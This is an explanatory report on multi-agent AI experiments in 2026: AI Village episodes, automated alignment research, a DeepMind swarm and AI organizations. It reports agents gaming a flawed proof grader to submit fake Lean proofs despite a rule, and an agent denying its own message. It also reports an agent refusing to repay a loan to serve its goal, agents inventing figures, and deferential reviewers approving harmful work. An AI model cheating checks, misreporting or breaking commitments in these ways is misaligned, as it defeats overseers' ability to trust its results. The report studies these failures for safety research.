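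GPT-5 was never a saboteur in the game, but it had technical problems on the first day and was unusually quiet, which made the other agents suspicious. On the second day, DeepSeek-V3.2 examined a script that GPT-5 had indented badly. Kozobarich reports that DeepSeek assigned the letters E and G to the irregular spacing, got the string EGGEEEGEEGGEEG and took it for a possible hidden signature. Tekofsky writes in *Can Agents Fool Each Other?* that every other agent went along with this, and that GPT-5 apologized.

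The string would have been poor evidence even if the spacing had encoded letters. In a sequence of 14 letters, each equally likely to be E or G, "EGG" appears about 90% of the time, so almost any badly indented script could have incriminated its author. Applying the same mapping to another agent's script would have exposed the problem, but neither account mentions an agent trying this.

A few days later the group voted just as unanimously against Claude Opus 4.5. This time the group was right, because a scanner had found the word "omelet" in the agent's code. The size of the majority therefore did not indicate whether the evidence was good.

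The agents did better when they reviewed code than when they judged one another. They scanned for more than 45 banned words and required two reviewers for each change. AI Digest counts only two egg references that got through, out of more than 300 proposed changes. One was a phoenix, which was missing from the list of banned words. The other, by Opus 4.6, was styling code that drew an egg-shaped outline without words. The agents repeatedly declared a perfect defence that day while this outline was in the finished code, because their scanner could read only text.

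### A confession and a denial

During the game, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned in a routine progress update that it had rolled a 1. Opus 4.5 pointed this out, but Sonnet 4.5 denied revealing anything. When Opus 4.6 produced the timestamped logs, Sonnet 4.5 insisted that the others were confusing its private memory with the chat. Some agents couldn't find the message. Opus 4.5, which had read it, apologized for "amplifying unverified information". Kozobarich writes that by the end of the day the group had lost confidence in its own records.

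The rules told saboteurs to hide their role, so Sonnet 4.5's denial may have been part of the game rather than a false memory. The other agents had no such reason to doubt the logs. They had to weigh a dated entry against the word of the agent with the most to gain from lying. Opus 4.5 had given way to a firm statement from Sonnet 4.5 once before, in November 2025, when it disowned its own reply to a blog reader.

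Failed searches misled the group again, as in the hunt for the contact list, even though Opus 4.6 had just said when the message appeared.

### When an organizer corrected the group

Claude Code, the command-line agent, had a technical failure during the game, and the others voted it out. The next day an organizer explained that the fault had been real. The agents acknowledged this but decided to let their vote stand.

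That decision was less stubborn than it sounds, because a vote removed an agent for only one day and by then there was nothing left to reverse. But one agent wrote in its memory that Claude Code had been "falsely claiming platform issues", although the organizer had told them the opposite. In later sessions, that agent would read the accusation with no sign that anyone had corrected it, and so have a reason to distrust Claude Code.

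Kozobarich concludes that human oversight does not automatically stabilize a group of agents if they can interpret, misremember or overwrite human input like any other information. The Village's design makes this easy because each agent decides, when it consolidates its memory, whether to keep an organizer's correction and how to word it.

She also finds that the agents usually accept human correction. In one case described in AI Digest's *Claude Opus 4.5*, a reader found seven errors in an article on the agent's blog, and the agent published a dated correction instead of quietly editing the text. The two known refusals concerned matters the agents had already settled among themselves: the vote against Claude Code, and the imaginary document of 2025, when they took a denial for gaslighting. They may have refused because accepting the correction meant contradicting other agents, which correcting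 a blog article doesn't require, but two cases are too few to show this.

### The prediction-market loan

From July 6 to November 6, 2026, each agent had its own goal. Opus 4.6 had to earn as much as possible on Manifold, a prediction market where people bet on future events in the site's own currency, mana (Ṁ). Opus 4.5 had to gain subscribers for its blog. GLM-5.2, a text-only model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had to "maximize AI wellbeing in the world". GLM-5.2 kept a numbered catalogue of patterns, in which Pattern 14 covered attempts to pressure or manipulate agents.

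Opus 4.6 borrowed Ṁ5,000 from a Manifold user called Bayesian, with Opus 4.5 relaying messages between them. Its mana was tied up in bets, including some on the tennis player Jannik Sinner, for whom it had hallucinated two Grand Slam titles. The loan was due on August 7. floomf2653 reconstructed what followed from the Village's recordings, in Pacific time:

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| August 6, about 11:51 a.m. | Opus 4.6 realizes that it cannot easily raise the money by the next day. It considers selling its Sinner bets at a loss. |
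| 1:55 p.m. | Opus 4.5 asks three Manifold users to send money. Immediately afterwards somebody breaks into Opus 4.6's account and sends most of its mana away, and Opus 4.5 tells the users not to send any. |
| 2:24 p.m. | One of those users, acting as a go-between, asks Opus 4.5 to have Opus 4.6 send all its mana to Bayesian. Opus 4.6 refuses to act on a relayed message and asks for an email. |
| 3:16 p.m. | GLM-5.2 records a repeat of the request as instance 58 of Pattern 14. |
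| 3:24 p.m. | After reading more messages, GLM-5.2 concludes that there is a "coordinated 3-party pressure campaign" and warns the group. |
| 3:57 p.m. | Opus 4.6 changes a line in its memory file from "IGNORE ALL SPAM" to "IGNORE ALL PRESSURE from loan campaign". |
| August 7, 9:42 a.m. | Opus 4.5 finds messages that it sent the day before, does not remember them and suspects that somebody hacked it. |
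| 12:07 p.m. | Opus 4.6 states that it will not repay Bayesian, even if another user, aydi, gives it the full amount. |

A spectator who had been following the Village for several days wrote the reconstruction, but its chronology holds up fairly well. The links to the recordings match the times in the text, except for the first time, which floomf2653 marks as approximate and whose link points to 12:02 p.m. One passage dates GLM-5.2's monitoring to August 5, but the link beside it leads to August 6.

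AI Digest's *Claude Opus 4.6* confirms the loan, the relay through Opus 4.5, the breach and the refusal. It adds that the intruder took Ṁ1,765 after getting the account's access token from a file that any user of the machine could read. Claude Sonnet 5.5, a language model, wrote that page, so it is a second reading of the Village's record, not independent evidence.

### What was real and what the group added

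Half an hour after a real theft, Opus 4.6 received a second-hand demand to hand over everything it had left. It sensibly refused and asked for direct contact. It was also sensible to restrict access to the file, report the theft to the organizers and check the technical headers of emails to see who had sent them. Some of the messages were hostile, with Bayesian using the word "scam". The intruder turned out to be less of a threat, since the mana came back and, according to floomf2653, the breach was later judged to be "white hat" hacking, meaning a break-in intended to expose a weakness.

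GLM-5.2's warning went further than this evidence. The three parties it described were the lender, the go-between and one other user. The lender could have asked for his money the day before it was due, and the other two could have repeated the request, without any plan. The warning also put everyone who mentioned the loan in one category. When aydi offered to help cover the debt, Opus 4.5 called the offer "VERY suspicious" and took it for another case of Pattern 14.

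Manifold charges Ṁ10 to send a message and gives the payment to the recipient, so dozens of people who urged Opus 4.6 to repay the loan also gave it small sums. One user sent Ṁ5,000 and asked that it go toward the loan. On August 6 the agents counted such messages as pressure, but three of them later wrote in a draft article that the community had "spontaneously restored the balance to over Ṁ5,800". Neither account addressed the senders' request to repay the loan.

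| What the agents believed | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|
| Somebody broke into Opus 4.6's account | True |
| Opus 4.6 should not send mana on the strength of a relayed message | Sound, but it has no bearing on whether the agent owed the money |
| Three parties were coordinating their pressure | They made similar requests, and nothing shows that they had planned it |
| The later messages were part of a hostile campaign | True of some, but others were offers of money or advice |
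| Users restored the balance out of support | Mostly message fees and a gift intended for the lender |
| Somebody impersonated Opus 4.5 | False, since Opus 4.5 had sent the messages itself |

### Why Opus 4.6 changed its mind

floomf2653 argues that GLM-5.2's framing caused the refusal. On the morning of August 6 Opus 4.6 was looking for ways to repay, and by 3:24 p.m. it had sent Ṁ100 in partial payment. Then it rewrote the line in its memory. The old line told it to ignore spam. The new one covered anything that looked like part of the campaign, which could include a polite reminder or a genuine offer of help. Arguments for repaying no longer had any effect.

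The agent gave a different reason, saying that sending Ṁ5,150 "would gut my balance and directly contradict my goal". AI Digest also blames the goal, describing a tendency to take on obligations that the goal later makes awkward to honour. An agent that has to maximize its mana loses mana with every repayment, so it does better by keeping what it borrowed.

The goal alone can't explain the reversal, because it was the same on the morning when the agent still planned to repay. The theft and the warning both came between that plan and the reversal, and a single run can't separate their effects. Lack of money is a poor explanation too. If the draft article's figure is right, Opus 4.6 had more than the Ṁ5,150 it needed, and some people had sent it mana for that purpose. Its arithmetic was also wrong, because if aydi had first sent it the full amount, passing that amount on would have left its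 balance unchanged.

### How Opus 4.5 came to suspect an impostor

At 2:24 p.m. on August 6, Opus 4.5 relayed to both the group and aydi the demand that Opus 4.6 send all its mana to Bayesian. About ten minutes later, Opus 4.5 told the other two users that Opus 4.6 wanted to hear from them directly by email. It did not tell aydi, so at the end of their conversation Opus 4.5 still appeared to support the demand.

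By the next morning the agents' memories contained a story about a campaign that Opus 4.6 was resisting. Opus 4.5 could not reconcile its own message with that story and doubted that it had written the message. GLM-5.2 accepted that an impostor might be involved, and the agents' draft article listed the supposed impersonation as instance 66 of Pattern 14. If an impostor had sent the message, it should have appeared among the account's messages but not among Opus 4.5's recorded actions. The agents had a tool for searching the Village's history, and the previous afternoon's record showed Opus 4.5 writing the message.

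GLM-5.2 was also a poor choice of second opinion because it had supplied the story behind the claim it was checking, and the claim came from its regular co-author, Opus 4.5. GLM-5.2 could not post to the blog itself, so it wrote most of the articles there with Opus 4.5, which published them.

A person, floomf2653, eventually corrected this by writing the reconstruction as a reply to the agents' draft. AI Digest reports that Opus 4.5 later learned that its alarm was probably a hallucination caused by missing context.

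The group's version still outlasted the correction in places. In November 2026, Sonnet 5.5 described the episode in its summary of Opus 4.6 as "a pressure campaign of impersonators and relayed demands". In its summary of Opus 4.5, it also wrote that the agent had hallucinated the reply to a blog reader in November 2025, although both replies were real. Sonnet 5.5 is newer than any agent in either episode. A model that summarizes what agents wrote will often repeat their conclusions, and a better model does not help much if the mistaken conclusions take up more of the record than the corrections.

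### Fifteen agents and Gemini's adversary

Six weeks before the loan, the same group had talked one of its members, Gemini 2.5 Pro, out of a false belief. Gemini had spent part of 2025 convinced that faults had trapped it. In 2026 it claimed, in a "Hostile Environment Manifesto" quoted in AI Village's *Saving Gemini*, to have proof of a "hostile, intelligent adversary operating through the system". AI Digest's *Help Gemini 2.5 Pro!* (2026) reports that Gemini had documented 58 supposed attacks in the preceding week and wanted to publish the manifesto on Hyphanet, a network designed to resist censorship.

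On June 22 the organizers asked all the other agents to help Gemini, and allowed them to operate its computer on request. They told the agents to remain true to what they thought was "logical and real", which discouraged them from playing along.

Gemini first asked for help dismantling its firewall. Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 suggested that Gemini might be mistaken, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.2 urged it to leave the firewall alone, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 told it bluntly that the problem was imaginary. As the advice accumulated, Opus 4.8 proposed that everyone wait for an answer.

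The agents then steered Gemini towards two tests that would have failed if somebody had been blocking its network. One used curl, a command-line program that fetches web pages, and the other simulated a software installation. Both succeeded. GPT-5.4 loaded Hyphanet's download page on Gemini's computer, and Opus 4.6 explained that the blocked connections Gemini had found were normal firewall behaviour. Gemini wrote that the tests "conclusively" disproved its hypothesis and formally retracted it. By the end of the session it had installed Hyphanet and published an account of the retraction there.

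AI Village reports that the recovery took nine minutes. The timeline lists the organizers' request at 16:00 and the network evidence at 17:04, so the nine minutes probably cover only part of the exchange.

This correction was reliable because the tests gave Gemini a result that did not depend on anyone's opinion, not because the helpers agreed. In experiments by Xu and colleagues, groups of agents talked models out of right answers, and the 14 helpers could probably have talked Gemini into something false. According to AI Digest, nobody had asked earlier whether curl worked, although the agents had been reading Gemini's reports for weeks. They intervened only when the organizers told them to.

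The correction was still in Gemini's memory a week later, but AI Village found that Gemini now blamed bugs for everything instead of an adversary. But AI Digest's *Gemini 2.5 Pro*, updated in November, states that the retraction "didn't hold for long". Gemini twice panicked that all its code repositories had vanished when it had misread a list. It still blamed its tools before checking them, and it backed down when someone showed it the logs. The June tests had corrected one belief without changing how Gemini formed such beliefs.

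floomf2653 thinks GLM-5.2 should have seen that Opus 4.5 needed the same kind of help in August. But GLM-5.2 joined the Village on July 3, after the intervention. Opus 4.6 had been there, and had been among the first to suggest that Gemini was wrong about its adversary.

### Older and newer models

Newer models performed better at many individual tasks. In the sabotage game, Tekofsky found that the older agents made more mistakes. DeepSeek-V3.2 hallucinated a die roll, and Claude Haiku 4.5 announced its sabotage plan in the group chat. The newest agents concealed their plans more carefully, but they too voted GPT-5 out.

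Newer models also distorted their own notes. During a fundraiser in spring 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro noticed that agents on social media were talking to themselves in circles, and it listed the discussions to avoid. *More capable AI, less money raised* (Tekofsky, 2026) reports that when the model compressed its memory, this sensible note became a warning that the discussions could cause "context collapse within the simulation". Tekofsky cautions that the 2025 and 2026 fundraisers do not allow a clean comparison between model generations.

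The agents also remained very agreeable. In 2025, the other agents agreed to 96% of o3's requests. AI Digest's 2026 pages, including *GLM-5.2*, report 97% agreement with requests from both Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2. Opus 4.6 was somewhat less agreeable itself, agreeing to 79% of the 108 requests it received. Agents that seldom refuse work may also seldom ask why it is necessary. AI Village gives an example from when the agents' goal was to train their own leader. GPT-5.5 proposed an inadequate specification, and Opus 4.7, then one of the most capable models, instantly agreed and expanded it. Opus 4.7's memory seemed to have primed it to seek consensus.

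Some agents did challenge one another more in the second half of the year:

- DeepSeek-V3.2 went on inventing performance figures from July to November, but AI Digest's *Each agent* (2026) reports that its peers corrected them. Sonnet 4.6 refused to go along when it tried to impose one on Gemini 2.5 Pro after the June intervention.
- Opus 4.7 reported daily active users for a project when it had only a total count of visits that could not distinguish one visitor from another. It thanked the agents that caught the errors, according to AI Digest's *Claude Opus 4.7*.
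- Opus 4.8 showed that supposed "systematic defects" in another group's work were an artefact, as AI Digest's *Claude Opus 4.8* recounts.
- Claude Fable 5 confronted a teammate that had invented an email address and some dates (AI Digest's *Claude Fable 5*).
- GLM-5.3 Flash attached screenshots and file hashes to its findings from its first day (AI Digest's *GLM-5.3 Flash*). o3 had quoted hashes too, but for files that did not exist.

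In these examples, an agent could usually inspect something such as a file, a count or an address. Agents had less to inspect when they judged people's motives, as with the loan, or whether a whole project was worthwhile. For example, GLM-5.2's catalogue of wellbeing patterns grew to more than 81,000 entries by November 6, and Gemini 3.8 Flash, a model from September, certified them. GLM-5.2 decided that its first 200 patterns were worth more than the rest only after the goal had ended.

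On November 11 the agents started a census of the world's AI agents, under a rule that whoever found an entry could not also approve it. GLM-5.2 did well as a reviewer, comparing excerpts with their sources byte by byte and flagging duplicates. AI Digest suggests that its work improves when someone else can reject it. The rule worked less well with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which approved a batch of 12 items after checking three.

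## Agent groups that do research and run companies, 2026

A reviewer of research has less to check against than a reviewer in the Village's census, who could compare each entry with its source. If agents choose the question, run the experiments and referee the paper, a mistake they all make can pass every stage, and the people who receive the result will see several approvals and no objections.

### The argument about unchecked error

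The worry is greatest for alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems behave as people intend. AI companies hope to hand much of this work to agents. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Joe Carlsmith (2025) called automating it very important, with a real chance of success and many ways to fail. According to a summary of Carlsmith's talk on the essay, much of the difficulty lies in telling good alignment research from bad. Experiments give feedback on whether an idea works, but conceptual work, such as an argument about how a future system will reason, gives much less.

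Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, develop this into a more specific argument. They imagine a chain in which each generation of agents helps people align the next one and write the safety assessment for it. A scheming agent could sabotage the work. The agents and their human colleagues could also fail to find a solution, but then everybody would know that they had failed. Bowkis and colleagues set both cases aside and argue that the chain can still break without any bad intent:

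1. Alignment research includes important "fuzzy" tasks, which have no clear criteria for success.
2. Many of these tasks are hard for people to supervise.
3. The research will therefore contain systematic errors that both people and agents miss, and the safety assessment will be persuasive and wrong.

The argument depends on the errors being systematic. If the findings that support the assessment all rest on one wrong assumption, they fail together, no matter how many there are. The same is true of reviewers whose errors are correlated.

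People could catch such errors by reading the agents' work, but agents can produce more than people can read. In a 2026 research talk, *Where does the race to automate AI research end?*, Lermen argues that oversight breaks down at scale and that automation will speed up work on AI capabilities more than work on alignment. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents at OpenAI acted for days on a belief about their scoring that investigators found was wrong. METR (2026), which helped investigate, had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that it called often unreliable.

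A commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research?* explained why capabilities research and alignment research might speed up unequally. Companies can eventually tell from revenue whether capabilities research has succeeded, and they can try again if a project fails. Alignment researchers have only human judgment, which may be faulty, to tell them whether their work has succeeded, and they may not get a second chance after a serious failure.

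### Proofs and fixed scores

One reply is that much research can already be checked by methods that don't depend on the agents' training. A proof checker accepts or rejects a proof regardless of what the agents believe, a test can fail, and a replication can produce a different number.

The clearest example is mathematics written in Lean, a programming language for proofs, where a small program called the kernel checks every step of a proof. In *unsorry*, an open project, agents built on Claude, Gemini or OpenAI models prove unproved statements and submit the proofs to the kernel. Later agents can build on each accepted proof. Even if every agent in the project shared a wrong idea about how to prove something, the kernel would reject any invalid proof based on it. But the kernel does not check whether a statement was worth proving, and most research questions are not statements in Lean.

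Experiments can also be judged by fixed scores. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), a project of the Anthropic Fellows Program, agents tried to reduce ten kinds of failure in a language model, including deception and sycophancy, that public benchmarks already measured. The agents proposed training methods and data to improve several safety scores at once while largely preserving the model's general abilities.

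Their best methods significantly reduced the failures. The methods also worked on a benchmark the researchers had held back, in longer conversations that probed the model's behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. The held-back benchmark is the most useful check here because agents that optimize for a score can learn its quirks, and a method that only exploited those quirks would probably have failed on a test it was not designed for.

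The researchers also gave 28 experienced people up to eight hours to devise one-shot methods for the same benchmarks. Those methods did worse than the agents' best, and starting the agents from the humans' ideas did not improve their results. The comparison was uneven because it matched a day's human work against the winner of an automated search, but the agents evidently did not need a person to suggest what to try.

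The agents did need a person to define success. Before they started, somebody had defined deception well enough to write a test for it, and Bowkis and colleagues worry mainly about that kind of judgment. The result shows that agents can do alignment research when the scoring is sound, but not what happens when the scoring is wrong.

### A hundred agents and 71 problems

On September 3, 2026, six researchers published *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*, which describes an experiment at Google DeepMind. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, the researchers wanted to see how a large group of agents collaborates and had not set out to test for cheating.

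Researchers asked 100 Gemini 3.1 Pro agents to prove 71 mathematical statements in Lean. The problems ranged from simple ones to unsolved conjectures, Clark reports in *Import AI 472*. The agents could post on a public board, send one another private messages and browse a shared library. The system automatically added every accepted proof to the library. The researchers told the agents to submit genuine proofs and warned them that the system would detect any attempt to bypass verification and give it no credit.

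The run began at 11:18. By 12:15 the group had correctly solved 37 problems. Then one agent, prover-theta, found a flaw in the program that graded the submissions. Over the next 27 minutes the program accepted the group's fake solutions to the other 34 problems.

For the first hour, the agents solved a problem about every 90 seconds. Once the flaw was known, the grader accepted a solution about every 48 seconds, although no one had been able to solve the remaining problems until then. The final score was 71 out of 71, but only 52% of the solutions were genuine. Someone who saw only that score would have had one strong reason to doubt it, because the set included unsolved conjectures.

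DeepMind's researchers sorted the agents into four groups:

| Group | Share | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiters | 9% | Used the flaw in spite of the rule |
| Converts | 5% | Refused at first, then used it |
| Whistleblowers | 24% | Refused, and warned other agents or complained to the organizers |
| Unaware | 62% | Went on working until no problems were left |

The flaw spread mainly through the library. Agents that browsed it for good techniques found the false proofs, worked out how they had passed the grader and wrote the method into their own reference files. Prover-theta recorded its discovery in memory as a breakthrough to keep for future runs. Agents in the Village had spread false claims by repeating them, but here an agent could spread the flaw without saying anything, because the grader had approved the proof and the library displayed it as a success.

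### The rule that looked like a bluff

Some agents that had hesitated saw false proofs enter the library without penalty. One concluded that the warning in its instructions "now appears to be a bluff".

The agent was right on the narrow point, since only the flawed grader enforced the rule. But the instructions contained both a rule and a threat, and the evidence in the library showed only that the threat was empty. It had no bearing on whether the agents should submit genuine proofs. The converts acted as if the rule no longer applied because the threat was empty.

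The agents also had a motive to cheat. Each problem belonged permanently to whichever agent first submitted an accepted solution, so an honest agent could work on a proof for half an hour and lose the problem to a fake. According to Clark, agents gave up on honest work after cheats had repeatedly taken their problems. One agent wrote, "I need to accelerate my cheating speed now!" Both the belief and the incentive encouraged cheating, and the run does not show which mattered more.

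Most of the group never faced this choice. The 62 unaware agents had no reason to doubt that their colleagues had solved the problems, so for them the library was a shared false record. Studying it also wasted agents' time. Prover-beta, which audited the library, told three peers that they could not follow certain proofs because "there is no math".

### Why the objectors could not stop it

The 24 whistleblowers outnumbered the 14 agents that cheated, and they had evidence. Prover-rho built a test that confirmed the flaw, declined to exploit it, posted a public warning and filed a bug report. Prover-beta demanded disqualifications and stopped working in protest. Prover-phi asked the organizers to cancel the cheaters' credit and reopen the problems, and guessed that the exercise was a test of alignment. Several agents, including some that had cheated, proposed repairs to the grader.

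None of this stopped the false solutions. DeepMind's whistleblowers refused to go along, but their complaints went to a feedback channel that nobody monitored until the run was over. The agents had no way to dispute a solution or penalize whoever had submitted it. False proofs entered the library automatically, but only an organizer could remove them, and agents used the flaw to go through the remaining problems in only 27 minutes. Unlike the whistleblowers, the manager in Anthropic's shop had the power to refuse, but it usually agreed.

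A modest check from outside would have been enough. If a person had picked five of the 71 accepted proofs at random and read them, the chance of picking only genuine ones would have been about 3%:

(37/71) × (36/70) × (35/69) × (34/68) × (33/67) ≈ 0.03

It might also have worked to hold each accepted proof until a second program had checked it, provided that program did not have the same flaw.

All 100 agents ran on the same model, yet some cheated and others led the protest. Copies of a model often make the same mistakes on the same question, but these copies had different mathematical personas and had seen different things by the time they had to choose. Agents that share a model can therefore disagree in useful ways, but an operator who looks only at the group's final answer will miss the disagreement.

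The Indian Express' *AI agents cheat, can they also catch cheaters?* quotes the researchers' proposal for graduated sanctions and rules that the agents choose collectively. These ideas come from the political economist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage shared resources such as fisheries. The researchers also argue against cutting off communication, because the channels that spread the flaw also let agents discover and report it, and agents without an official channel may improvise one that nobody can monitor.

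The shared library helped the cheating spread, which weakens the case for open channels. The agents had shared every accepted proof for almost an hour before one of them discovered the flaw, and the discovery then reached the others through the library. Without the library, each agent that cheated would have had to find the flaw alone or hear of it in a message. There would also have been no audit, but the audit changed nothing in this run. Only a second run without the library could show whether the library does more harm by spreading the flaw than good by making an audit possible. The Next Web reports that the behaviour recurred in independent runs, so the cheating was not a fluke, though the exact shares may depend on this model and these rules.

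### Research without an answer key

Most research has neither a grader nor a kernel to check it. In 2025 the AI Village's agents designed an experiment on human subjects and recruited people for it, but ran it without a control condition. The answers could still describe the participants, but without a comparison group they could not show the effect of anything. No outside check flagged the omission, as a failed test would have done in software.

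In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of work more carefully. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other a way to detect when a model for tabular data is given unfamiliar data. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing time to write its own paper, and it could delegate work to subagents. An author of each original paper then graded the agent's paper as a conference reviewer would.

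Both papers failed, scoring 2 and 1 on a scale of 6, because the agents showed poor judgment. They did all the engineering, running hundreds of experiments, repairing broken machines and compiling finished documents, which most of the researchers' colleagues had not expected. Both agents started with reasonable hypotheses much like those of the human authors, but they tested them on small or artificial datasets and dropped them when the first results were disappointing. The second agent tried six statistics of its own design and concluded that no useful signal existed, which the reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called "a huge leap".

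An early conclusion of this kind does damage similar to that of a false entry in a memory file, because the agent builds the rest of its work on it and seldom revisits it. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and did not fundamentally change direction afterwards.

To prevent this, the researchers had barred the agents from writing during the first 48 hours, but they let a subagent lift the ban if it judged the exploration sufficient. The first agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The second committed to one about 40 hours ahead of schedule. Both runs ended with more than half of the budget for model use unspent.

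### A strict reviewer that changed little

The agents also had a reviewer, a subagent that was given only the finished paper and a conference review form. Like Andon Labs' oversight agents, it took no part in the work it judged. It never recommended acceptance, and it gave the second agent's paper a "Weak Reject" in each of ten rounds of revision.

Kirgis and colleagues compared these reviews with the human ones and found broad agreement on many of the weaknesses. The automated reviewer had noticed, for example, that the first agent had picked its test cases by hand. But it listed fundamental objections like this one alongside many minor ones, and the agents gave them similar weight. They added caveats and narrowed their claims until they could call the paper honest, and seldom reran the study with a sounder design.

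The agents were also selective about which reviewers they cited, which limits the value of adding a stricter one. Of three external reviewing tools, one was lenient and recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited it in their final reports.

It is uncertain how good the strict reviewer was, because both papers deserved rejection and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. Testing it would require some good papers as well. Still, the experiment separates noticing errors from correcting them, and in these runs the main obstacle was correcting them.

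The agents corrected themselves where an experiment could settle a question. The first agent tested a rival method with an equal training budget and gave up its headline claim when the result overturned it. The second got a result that seemed to reverse its main finding, checked the statistics and found an error. The researchers checked the logs and code and found no significant attempt to misrepresent results.

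Other systems have done worse. Library Learning Space reports that Nihar Shah of Carnegie Mellon University and his colleagues examined two well-known tools for automated research, Agent Laboratory and the AI Scientist v2. Both had made up data and had run an experiment several times but reported only the best outcome. Finding this took a lot of detective work.

Replication should expose made-up data, because the experiment will not give the published numbers, but it does almost nothing to catch a shared error in the conclusions drawn from the results. It would not have helped with Kirgis and colleagues' papers, where the agents supplied a script that reproduced every result but the conclusions did not follow from those results.

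Blind peer review, the usual remedy for faulty reasoning, is not a dependable outside check. In 2014 and again in 2021, NeurIPS sent a set of papers to two committees, which disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a developer can also submit many automated papers and announce only the acceptances.

The researchers acknowledge that their study covers only two papers, that the graders knew an AI had written them, and that the graders had spent months on the same questions using their own methods. Another run on one of the questions, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, reproduced nearly all the failures, so they were probably not specific to one model. Newer models may do better, and the researchers plan to test some. The study does not compare groups with single agents, so it does not show whether a team would have abandoned its hypotheses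 later than a single agent would.

### Organizations of agents compared with single agents

A business proposal has no correct answer to check it against, and one that harms people can still look like good work. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked whether a group of agents makes more harmful choices than the same model working alone. They define an AI organization as agents with different roles that communicate and work towards a common goal.

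In ten of their 12 tasks, the organization was a consultancy. Managers, specialists and interns exchanged emails, and one agent wrote the final proposal. The researchers modelled the clients' requests on cases in which US federal agencies had taken action against companies. In one, a regional bank wanted higher profits, a goal that Countrywide Financial had pursued through discriminatory lending. A language model scored each proposal for business value and for how well it followed Anthropic's published principles for its Claude models. The single agent received the same request and had to simulate a discussion among the same roles.

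With Claude Opus 4.1, the organizations wrote better but much less ethical business proposals than single agents did. In a sample of 74 proposals, their ethics scores averaged 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.85 for single agents. Human raters who did not know which system had written each proposal gave scores of 0.38 and 0.72, respectively.

Single agents refused more often, and refusals got a perfect ethics score, which accounted for about 22% of the gap. The rest remained when the researchers compared only proposals that answered the request.

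The other two tasks involved software that the researchers could score by running it. In the first, agents built a news recommender from data in which false stories attracted more views. Single agents mostly combined a language model's predictions with fixed safeguards, such as a filter for unreliable sources, while organizations mostly left the safeguards out. In the second, agents decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Treatment cost eight times as much as discharge. Organizations produced most of the cheapest policies, which also missed the most cases.

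### How a warning gets lost in a company

Shen and colleagues found two explanations in the transcripts, the first of which is the division of labour. A manager agent split the job into parts, and anything it did not write into a part tended to be lost. Agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, but agents that searched the web or projected revenue did not. A single agent, by contrast, saw the whole problem. A doubt can get lost in the same way when an agent shortens its notes.

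Second, the agents that noticed a problem could not make the others act. In the consultancy, agents that were focused on their own tasks ignored emails about ethics and then stopped writing to the senders. If an agent refused to take part, the rest of the company carried on without it. DeepMind's whistleblowers could at least still post to everyone.

In the software company, the reviewers were too deferential. One agent devised a script that evaluated the recommender in a way that maximized misinformation, and asked the agent in charge of the ranking engine to approve it. The second agent had built a more balanced algorithm but approved the script without mentioning the conflict. Other reviewers ran the existing tests and signed off. The researchers suspect that having a reviewer makes each agent less careful because it assumes another agent is responsible. The transcripts are consistent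 with this explanation, but the main comparison does not separate this effect from others.

The structure of the organization made little difference. Across 90 randomly generated consultancies of three to 16 agents, strict hierarchies and companies run from a central hub scored slightly lower on business and ethics. Simple review-based interventions did not close the gap between organizations and single agents.

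A better model did more. The researchers repeated the comparison with the newer Claude Opus 4.5. The table shows how much higher or lower the organizations scored than single agents:

| Task | Business, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | +0.55 | +0.06 | −0.48 | −0.05 |
| Sepsis treatment | +0.16 | +0.01 | −0.15 | −0.01 |
| News recommender | +0.09 | +0.10 | −0.14 | −0.14 |

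In the first two tasks, the ethical gap between single agents and organizations nearly closed, and the organizations lost their business advantage. In the news task, Opus 4.5 made both more cautious by the same amount, so the gap did not change. A company that tested the new model only as a single agent would have seen the improvement in that task but not the gap.

OpenAI's models showed no consistent gap in ethics between single agents and groups, but this is only partly reassuring. Single agents running on GPT-4.1 already scored low on ethics, so a group had little room to do worse. GPT-5-mini organizations often failed at business because their agents did not send emails or formatted them wrongly. The tasks deliberately put profit and ethics in conflict, so the results do not show how often the problem would arise in ordinary work.

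Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* draws a similar conclusion from three real incidents: safety properties often fail to carry over from individual agents to groups. Three prominent incidents cannot establish how often this happens. Experiments by Shen and colleagues support the claim more firmly for Opus 4.1, and suggest that for newer models, whether safety properties carry over depends on the task.
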